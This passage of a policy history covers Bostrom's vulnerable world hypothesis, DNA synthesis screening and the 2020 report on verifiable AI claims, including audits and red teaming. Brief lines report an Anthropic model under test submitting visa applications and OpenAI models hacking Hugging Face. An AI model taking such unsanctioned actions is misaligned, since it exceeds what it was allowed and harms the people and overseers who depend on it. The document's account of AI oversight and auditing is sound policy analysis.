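Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He finds the first two weak. Halting all technological development would mean stopping inventive work everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe under his definition. Avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of research or developing protective technologies first is more realistic. But if destruction remains easier than defence, developing protective technologies first only delays the danger.

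Changing people's motives fails as a protection against Type 1 vulnerabilities because so few dangerous people are needed. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each attack killed a million people, 1,200 successful attacks would reach the threshold of 15% of humanity killed, so only about one in seven of these people would have to succeed.

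Halving the number of willing attackers would help surprisingly little. Suppose a new weapon would need anywhere from one to 100,000 of them to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of devastation would be about 78% with 8,000 willing attackers and about 72% with 4,000. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to estimate that halving the group would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%.

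The figure of one in a million is a guess, and the result depends on what people would do in a situation that has never existed. Many people who fantasise about mass murder might never act, but the number who would is unlikely to be zero, because terrorist groups have sought weapons of mass destruction. One of them, Aum Shinrikyo, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

Motives matter more in Type-2a cases, where a few governments hold the weapons. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less frightening between countries that get along as well as Finland and Sweden. For Type 2b, Bostrom suspects that a gain of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world's population to do something slightly harmful. Even if it took twice as large a gain to tempt people, this would prevent disaster only when the gain was between one and two times the amount that would previously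 have tempted enough of them to cause it.

### Watching everyone for $140 a year

This leaves policing and global governance. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck that constantly transmits video and sound. AI flags suspicious activity to human "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other systems monitor the officers for abuse.

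He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't specify which measure of GDP he used, in the text or the notes, and in 2019 the estimate held on only one of the two common measures. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), or 0.8% after adjusting for price differences between countries (roughly $135 trillion). World GDP at market exchange rates has since passed $112 trillion, so the $1.12 trillion needed to monitor eight billion people would now be less than 1% on either measure.

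The system would also have to be extremely reliable. If 8,000 people each tried to release a pathogen that could devastate civilisation, and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. For a 99% chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. False alarms would be easier to handle. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would receive about 22 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, these would require about 460,000 officers working eight hours a day, which a trillion-dollar budget could cover.

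Policing within countries does not stop governments that want to use a weapon themselves. For this, Bostrom suggests a global authority that could, for example, order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and check that they had complied, though a single dominant superpower could in principle do the same. A Type-1 danger might require both policing and a global authority, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens could start a pandemic that killed people everywhere. He considers such a country comparable to a failed state that harbours terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Neither remedy clearly deals with Type 0, because a well-coordinated world could still make an honest mistake.

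### When the remedy is the catastrophe

In 2019 several headlines presented Bostrom as an advocate of mass surveillance. He had written that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that he had not weighed it against the reasons on the other side. He lists some of those reasons. Surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because no rival country would remain to show a better way.

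His earlier work makes this objection stronger. A permanent world dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under his 2013 definition, but the death of 15% of humanity need not. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that an easily used weapon devastates civilisation, and one in ten such disasters would be permanent. The weapon then adds one percentage point of existential risk. If universal surveillance removed this danger but carried a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, it would double the existential risk while saving an expected 120 million lives. Someone who follows maxipok would have to reject the surveillance, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept it.

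Surveillance could also create new vulnerabilities. In another note, Bostrom describes a ruler who no longer fears revolt because a centralised AI police force can suppress any resistance, and no longer needs workers because robots have replaced them. Such a ruler might have an incentive to kill much of the population. Bostrom counts this as a special case of Type 2a. He also observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

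Bostrom's main reply is that a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, while a blog post could turn a laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. Countries also cooperate slowly. They have not got rid of nuclear weapons despite decades of obvious danger, and they spent well over $10 trillion on them during the Cold War. He therefore suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could operate it, and it would reveal only the information needed for each decision. Building it carefully in calm times might also prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

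That last point is a good one, since governments do tend to expand their powers after attacks. But Bostrom also quotes a warning from 2013 that cameras installed under strict legal limits would be "difficult to dismantle" if the wrong people came to power. Safeguards have to work for as long as the system exists, possibly for centuries, and whoever controls the system will have the best means of weakening them. The timing argument supports preparing for biological attacks in advance, but not necessarily putting a camera on everyone.

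### A claim with no deadline

The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy because its definition sets no deadline. If each major invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one is about 63% after 1,000 inventions and 99% after 5,000. Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technology, which adds many more balls to the urn. Someone could accept the hypothesis because they expect a black ball within 10,000 years, and still see no reason to build a surveillance system this century.

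The required change is also vague. In his informal introduction of the hypothesis, Bostrom says that survival would take "historically unprecedented" policing or global governance. In the formal version, he says only that civilisation must "sufficiently" leave its present condition. Countries dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals through an ordinary treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. If a future danger needed only a somewhat stronger treaty, the formal version might count as true while the informal one was false.

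In another respect, the definition is too strict. A technology with a 30% chance of devastating civilisation would be an emergency, but it wouldn't make devastation "extremely likely", so it wouldn't confirm the hypothesis.

Bostrom can reply that he offers the hypothesis mainly as a way to notice possibilities, and it does this well. He is less convincing when he says that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The strength of the case also depends on when the black ball is likely to appear, which type it is, and whether a less drastic measure would be enough. A government would learn more by asking how likely a Type-1 technology is within the next 20 years, and in which field.

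### Fragility without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that people focus too much on dangers with a simple story, such as a single terrible weapon, and too little on failures that spread through complicated systems. He hypothesizes that continued technological development makes these systems more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. The EA Forum page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* links this hypothesis to a "global polycrisis", in which crises in several systems make one another worse.

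Suppose a city's food supply depends on 100 links, from fertiliser plants to payment networks. Each link works 99.9% of the time, and a failure in any one stops deliveries. The whole chain works about 90% of the time. With 1,000 links, it works only 37% of the time, even if nobody invents anything dangerous or wishes anyone harm.

Manheim treats fragile worlds as a subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable ones, so his argument could make the original hypothesis more likely. But fragile worlds need a different remedy. Freedom tags would not keep a power grid running, and a world government might make matters worse by imposing the same systems everywhere. Spare capacity would help more. If each of the 1,000 links had an equally reliable backup that failed independently, the chain would work about 99.9% of the time.

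The example also shows that Manheim's hypothesis has to assume that dependence will keep growing faster than the capacity to repair and replace things. Otherwise collapse does not become almost certain, because technology can add backups as well as links, and a country that trades widely can often replace a failed supplier. However, companies have a reason to cut spare capacity, because it costs money every year and pays off only in a crisis. After FHI closed, Sandberg returned to the subject in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, which he co-wrote with Arnscheidt, Beard and others.

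Preparing for failure can help against deliberate attacks too. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, covers detection, attribution, response and resilience as well as prevention. Bostrom gives deterrence little weight because some attackers don't care about being caught. But he accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can afford to limit the damage to an acceptable level. Faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air could do this for some pathogens, even if nobody has identified the attackers beforehand.

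### 153 novices in a laboratory

A Type-1 technology seems most likely to come from biology, since a pathogen can spread by itself, and AI could make such a weapon easier to produce by giving unskilled people expert help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and without human guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

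The models made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made such work easy for anyone. Laboratory work also takes practical skills, such as handling living cells, that are hard to learn from a text conversation.

The result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for a precise comparison, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 (which would mean that AI made people worse) to 2.6.

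The trial also did not test the situation that worried Bostrom most. Five semi-skilled people working for a year would put in 260 person-weeks, more than 30 times what each novice had, and they could teach one another. People with some training may also gain more from AI, because they can tell when its advice is wrong.

The models were from mid-2025, and AI companies have since judged their newer ones to be more dangerous. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.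 These are companies' judgements about risk, not trials with novices, so they don't show that an untrained person could now succeed, but they make the 2025 result a poor guide to what someone could do with the latest models.

### Who may print DNA

Searches found no law, treaty or official strategy that cites the vulnerable world hypothesis. The word "vulnerability" is common in security policy, but usually with a different meaning. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), for example, uses a standard formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and vulnerability means a weakness in a system or institution. The European Research Council helped fund Bostrom's paper, but funding research does not mean endorsing its conclusions.

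Governments have done more with the kind of narrow measure that Bostrom recommends as a first step. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of equipment, and stricter identity checks on buyers of biological supplies. In his most specific proposal, governments would leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA to order.

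On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that does part of this. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

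| | Bostrom's proposals, 2019 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few closely monitored providers | Any supplier that meets federal standards |
| DNA synthesis machines | Not for sale to just anybody | Still for sale, but new ones must refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised |
| Customers | Stricter identity checks | Suppliers must verify who their customers are |
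| Reach | Higher standards worldwide | Recipients of US federal life sciences funding |

The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening services. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

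Wang (2026), in the Chinese news report *US Issues New Rules to Regulate Synthetic DNA*, quoted experts who welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that an attacker might get around the 50-nucleotide limit by ordering shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on information hazards in biology, noted that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

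*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the targets of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of success. After three tries at different suppliers, the chance would be 63%, though each failed order might alert the police. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen would need only one try, so the funder also wants to keep that information hard to find. Screening at this level would still be valuable protection, but Bostrom thinks a true black ball would require almost perfect reliability.

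Britain and the European Union have also moved towards screening. The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its planned Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. This would be much weaker than the global governance Bostrom describes, but governments could achieve it sooner.

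None of this is good evidence of FHI's influence. The US health department (HHS) proposed its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in November 2009, ten years before Bostrom's paper came out. The department wanted to stop people "with ill intent" from exploiting commercial DNA synthesis. Bostrom supplied a more general argument for a policy that biosecurity specialists already supported.

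The US policy's largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers who serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address synthesis screening, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a single law that covers every supplier selling to US and foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer.

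## The 2020 report on verifiable claims

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", published by Brundage and colleagues in April 2020, sets out how outsiders could check what AI developers say about themselves. More than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had no good way to find out whether any of them followed its own. Airline passengers can rely on safety laws, technical standards and institutions instead of trusting a manufacturer's advertising. Brundage and colleagues looked for similar safeguards for AI.

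The project began with an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco on trust in AI development generally. The authors later narrowed the subject to claims that outsiders can check, because they didn't want to write beyond their expertise. Specialists drafted the sections on their own fields. Five of the 59 authors listed FHI as an affiliation (Jade Leung, Carina Prunkl, Brian Tse, Allan Dafoe and Markus Anderljung), and ten listed OpenAI. Only the five lead authors, none of them at FHI, endorsed the whole text.

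### Turning a promise into a claim

The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification, which requires a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

The report gives "We will not create or sell AI systems that are intended to cause harm" as an example of what developers say. A company could keep this promise and still sell a model that explains how to make nerve gas, as long as it didn't intend anyone to use the model that way. A better claim would be that the model gives usable help with fewer than 1% of the chemical weapons requests in a large, sealed collection.

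Outside testers could check this by drawing requests at random. If the model refuses all 100 requests in a test, that is weak evidence, because a model that complies with 1% of such requests would still pass 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 requests, it would pass only 5% of the time.

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power divide such reasoning into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Here the evidence is 300 refusals, and the argument has to show that the refused requests resemble what real attackers would ask. This is the weak point, because an attacker might split one dangerous question into 20 harmless ones. Brundage and colleagues concede that narrow claims are easier to check than general ones, although general claims usually matter more to the public.

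Checkable claims could also ease the race between developers, because a company that can see its competitors slowing down for safety tests can do the same without worrying about falling behind.

### Auditors, attackers and bounty hunters

The report recommends ten mechanisms, four of which concern institutions. One of the four is third-party auditing, in which an independent organisation sees records and systems that a company won't publish, and reports whether the company's claims are true. The report considers several arrangements, including a government body that can punish companies and a private firm of experts. But it recommends only a task force to study how to conduct audits and who should pay for them, because nobody had established methods for auditing AI.

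Both failed and successful attacks in red teaming provide evidence about a system. The report recommends that developers attack their own systems and share their methods. It also suggests a professional community of red teamers who work across companies, so small developers could get help from people they couldn't afford to employ.

Bounties are payments to outsiders who find faults. Software companies already offered them for security flaws, and the report recommends that AI developers try them for bias and safety problems. If many skilled people look for a fault and nobody claims the prize, that supports the developer's claim, provided the prize is worth having. AI faults can be harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, but the report still suggests sometimes paying people who find them, because a warning helps users even without a fix.

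When an AI developer shares an incident, other developers benefit but the one that shares it bears the cost. Suppose ten developers each have one failure to report, and each report costs its developer $5 million in bad publicity and saves each of the other nine $1 million. If all ten report, each gains $4 million overall. But a developer that stays silent while the others report gains $9 million, so each has a reason to stay silent. The report recommends more sharing and suggests that a neutral organisation collect reports and remove names, which would lower the cost of reporting. Governments might also eventually require some reporting, according to the report.

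### Logs, explanations and private data

An audit trail is a log of how people built and used a system. After a driverless car crashes, investigators could use the log to find out whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and didn't brake. Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades, but AI had no comparable standard. The report recommends that standards bodies write one for safety-critical uses and publish it for free.

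Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works inside. It might eventually support claims that behavioural tests can't, such as that a model has no hidden aims. The report recommends that developers and funders direct more of this research towards risk assessment and audits. It also warns that a clear explanation can be wrong, and that researchers have trouble noticing this because they don't know the correct one.

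Privacy-preserving machine learning helps developers show that they protect people's data. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to hide individuals while keeping the overall pattern. The report illustrates this with a survey in which each person flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. If 40% say yes to an embarrassing question, about 25 percentage points come from the second flip and the other 15 from the half who answered honestly. The true figure is about 30%, but nobody can tell whether a particular yes was honest.

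Other methods keep the raw data on users' devices during training, or let a model compute on encrypted data. Few developers outside the largest companies had the skills to use these methods in 2020, so the report recommends shared tools and common standards for measuring them.

### Checking the chips

The last three mechanisms concern hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data even if an intruder controls the rest. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program it is running. A hospital could use this to check that a cloud company processes its records with the promised software. In one test on an ordinary processor, the protection lengthened each pass through the training data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and lowered the finished model's accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. The report recommended that industry and universities develop such features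 for specialised AI chips, which mostly lacked them.

The report also recommended that at least one laboratory account in detail for all the computing power it used in a single project. An auditor can compare this account with what the company owns. If a company has 50,000 chips and reports that a project used 20,000 of them for 100 days, the auditor can ask what the other 30,000 were doing. They may have been serving customers or training a model that the company hasn't disclosed.

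*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also recommended that governments pay for much more computing power for academics, who have no financial stake in a company's claims but often can't afford to test them.

Measuring computing power matters more now than in 2020, because laws use it to define which models they cover. Illinois's new AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A common way to estimate this total is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data and then by six. For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. If later training adds 15%, the total passes 10²⁶. California's SB 53 counts later training, but a developer still has to decide which operations count toward a model and which were part of a separate experiment. Chips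 also perform operations at different levels of precision, and a simple count gives a less demanding 8-bit operation the same weight as a 64-bit one.

The 2023 US executive order went further and required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large models. Its threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

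More recent proposals would have the chips themselves supply evidence. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, and a smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

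A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. To show that, the chip would have to keep a protected record that inspectors could match to a declared training run, and nobody yet does this routinely. The 2020 report discusses hardware checks in an appendix on arms control. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, whereas people can copy code very easily. But the authors call these ideas exploratory and expect major practical difficulties.

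### From recommendation to duty

| Mechanism | Position in 2020 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | No established methods for AI | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, and six companies have agreed to hire auditors |
| Red teaming | Some laboratories had teams, with few shared methods | Common at leading developers, and EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models |
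| Bias and safety bounties | Common for security flaws, rare for bias and safety | Several AI companies pay for some safety flaws |
| Incident sharing | A pilot database of publicly known cases | A legal duty in the EU and California, with further state laws on the way |
| Audit trails | Standard in aviation, immature in AI | The EU AI Act includes logging rules for high-risk systems |
| Interpretability | No agreed definition | Some developers use it to assess new models, without a common standard |
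| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Mostly limited to large companies | In commercial use, with US government guidance on differential privacy |
| Secure hardware | Available on ordinary processors | Available on some AI chips, with proposals for location checks |
| Measurement of computing power | No standard method | Legal thresholds exist, but developers largely measure themselves |
| Computing support for academics | Scattered grants | Public programmes in the US, Britain and the EU, still far smaller than industry's resources |

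The institutional mechanisms have advanced furthest. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to conduct internal and external red teaming, reward outsiders who report faults, and share more information about risks. These match three of the report's four institutional recommendations. The commitments did not include independent audits of whether the companies kept them.

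President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of this compulsory by requiring developers of the largest models to report red-team test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and three days later issued another that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The European Union put similar duties into legislation, which is harder to undo. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluation. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find qualified evaluators. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure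 and within ten days for a death.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In the example above, such laws would leave a company worse off for staying silent than for reporting. But regulators depend on companies to notice their own incidents, and a company with poor monitoring may find few to report.

The Trump administration has since moved back towards testing. In June 2026 the president signed an order for voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The government then kept the details confidential. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* describes criticism from supporters and opponents of AI regulation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI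 Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the details. Secret tests may still prevent harm, but the public can't use them to check a company's claims.

In October, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It acted after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

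Private donors have funded some of the increase in computing for academics. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori bought $108.3 million of computing time for universities and nonprofit organisations. The 2020 report had warned against relying on industry for this, because companies' support rises and falls with their profits. The American, British and European public programmes are closer to what the report recommended.

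### Auditors by 31 December

Miles Brundage, the report's first author and a former FHI research fellow, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after leaving OpenAI. The nonprofit wants every frontier developer to have outside auditors. Fortune (2026) reported its launch in January 2026. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

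Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation against relevant standards. This applies the 2020 report's idea to the largest companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper published with the launch, shares at least three authors with the 2020 report, including Markus Anderljung, who was at FHI in 2020.

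AVERI wants auditors to examine whole organisations as well as individual models, as Brundage explained in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). A developer can change a model a week after an auditor approves it, and may use a stronger, unreleased model internally. An audit of the company's testing and security would cover both cases.

According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an early version of New York's RAISE Act had already included compulsory audits, but the state dropped them after industry opposition. Illinois took up the idea in a bill, SB 315.

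OpenAI at first supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected AI companies from some liability if they met basic transparency requirements. After an outcry, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony in May 2026 that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Transformer believes this was the first time OpenAI had supported third-party audits in a state bill.

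OpenAI may have had several motives. In August an expert told Fortune (2026) that the company's support for safety legislation could help prevent a catastrophe but also hinder competitors. OpenAI also had reason to improve its reputation, since its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. An audit rule can be useful whatever the motive, but legislators should ask whether a smaller company could afford to comply.

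The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (Governing, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of any covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may matter more.

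The audits may never take place. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes a federal bill that would block state laws on third-party auditing and incident reporting before the federal system meant to replace them takes effect.

The White House meanwhile chose a faster, voluntary route. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that set no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines. The companies must also set up internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should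 aim to meet by then to review compliance.

There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet its commitment without letting the auditor examine anything for a year.

### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient. Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a body to oversee auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

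According to the 2020 report, auditors need a good reputation because a certificate from a firm known for leniency is worth little. Reputation helps only if customers or governments can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and they may not be able to until a disaster happens.

A better remedy is to have someone other than the audited company choose the auditor. In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could do the same for AI. Insurers could also demand audits, as The Decoder suggests, and they would have reason to avoid lenient auditors because they have to pay for accidents.

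Illinois legislators also worried about auditors' competence. In May the Republican leader in the state Senate, John Curran, complained that the bill would let even his next-door neighbour carry out an audit. Later amendments specified who could do audits and what they had to cover, according to Capitol News Illinois. The trade group NetChoice (2026) objected that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. The 2020 report had described much the same gap. Illinois's deadline gives the profession until 2028 to close it, and demand from six large companies may help more than another task force would.

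Even a competent and honest auditor may have little to measure a company against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that promises to test its models every week and misses one week fails, but it might have passed if it had promised only to test them "as appropriate." The law does specify what a framework must cover, and publication lets outsiders compare companies' promises. Still, passing such an audit doesn't show that a company's models are safe.

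Auditors also need enough access. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 100,000 requests. An auditor who sends 1,000 requests through the public service has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but if the service answers 100 million requests a day, it happens about 1,000 times a day. Auditors with access to the company's own test results, training records and staff could learn much more. Companies fear that such access would expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Secure hardware or encrypted computation, which are among the report's technical mechanisms, might let auditors test a model without being able to copy it.

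Red teaming has a similar weakness because the term doesn't specify how much work was done. One company might have three employees try to break its model for an afternoon, while another might give 50 outside specialists two months. Both can truthfully say they red-teamed their models. A company can make the claim verifiable by publishing who took part, how long they had, what access they got, what they found and what the company fixed. The 2020 report also warns that if everyone copies the same method, they may all miss the same flaws and feel safer than they should.

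### Borrowed practices

The institutional mechanisms all came from other fields. American law has required public companies to have independent audits since the 1930s, military planners used red teams during the Cold War, and the browser company Netscape offered bounties for software bugs in 1995. Aviation had incident reporting systems long before large language models existed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms already existed and needed to be extended. Co-author Heidy Khlaaf worked at Adelard, a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, so some of the report's expertise came directly from the older industries.

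The report's contribution was to put these practices together and show how each could support claims about AI. Some of its wording probably also reached the US government's 2023 executive order on AI. The report describes a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in plans, organisations or technology, often carried out by "dedicated 'red teams'" with an attacker's methods. The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", most often performed by "dedicated 'red teams'" using adversarial methods.

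Two groups of writers are unlikely to have chosen so many of the same words independently. The order's drafters may have taken them from an AI company's documents rather than from the report, but the shared wording is much better evidence of the report's influence than its general resemblance to later laws. It is weaker evidence of FHI's influence, since the report doesn't say which of its authors wrote the definition.

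## How the seven cases compare and how the ideas reached policy

The table compares the five ideas and two reports. In the last column, "good" means that a text borrows distinctive wording or that people from FHI helped write it. "Moderate" means documented contact as well as a resemblance, and "weak" means a resemblance that other sources could explain just as well.

| Case | Kind of origin | Term in official texts | Idea in official texts or practice | Change of meaning | Evidence that FHI was the cause |
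|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bostrom's coinage before FHI | US law, a UN pact, a British government publication | In part, through national risk assessments | Legislators dropped lost potential | Good for the British publication, weak for the law |
| Differential technological development | Bostrom's coinage before FHI | None found | In part, as when defenders get an AI model first | More about speeding up defence than slowing danger | Weak |
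| Information hazards | Coinage at FHI | Rare | Common, as when testers keep their questions private | AI researchers often mean leaks of private data | Good in biosecurity research, weak in law |
| Control problem | Older idea, standard form at FHI | "Loss of control" instead | In part, through the EU code of practice | Can include brief and reversible failures | Moderate, mostly indirect |
| Malicious use report | Joint work | Common | Common | Less about drones and state surveillance | Moderate in research, weak in government |
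| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Coinage at FHI, with older versions | None found | Only its mildest measures | Little | Weak |
| Verifiable claims report | Joint work | Rare, but a US order shares its wording on red teams | Common, through audits, red teaming and incident reports | From single claims to whole companies | Good for the report, weak for FHI's part in it |

No term coined at FHI has entered a major law by a well-documented route. Existential risk, the term legislators took up most readily, is older than the institute. The recommendations that governments turned into legal duties came mostly from the 2020 report, to which FHI contributed only a small part.

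### Advisers, secondments and alumni

FHI staff often advised officials in person. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015 about AI and international security, and Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Neither talk left an obvious trace in later law. Sandberg writes that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, the two subjects that the General Assembly took up in its 2024 pact and the attached declaration. Ord's advice is therefore more likely than the 2017 workshop report to have influenced those texts, though Sandberg doesn't record what the advice was or whether anyone used it.

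In Britain, FHI researchers helped to write *Future Proof* (2021), a report on resilience to extreme risks that a minister praised in a speech. Several junior researchers also went on secondment, a temporary loan to another organisation. A secondee can draft policy without anyone citing a paper, so secondments may have mattered more than the public record shows. Sandberg gives no names or departments, so this is hard to check.

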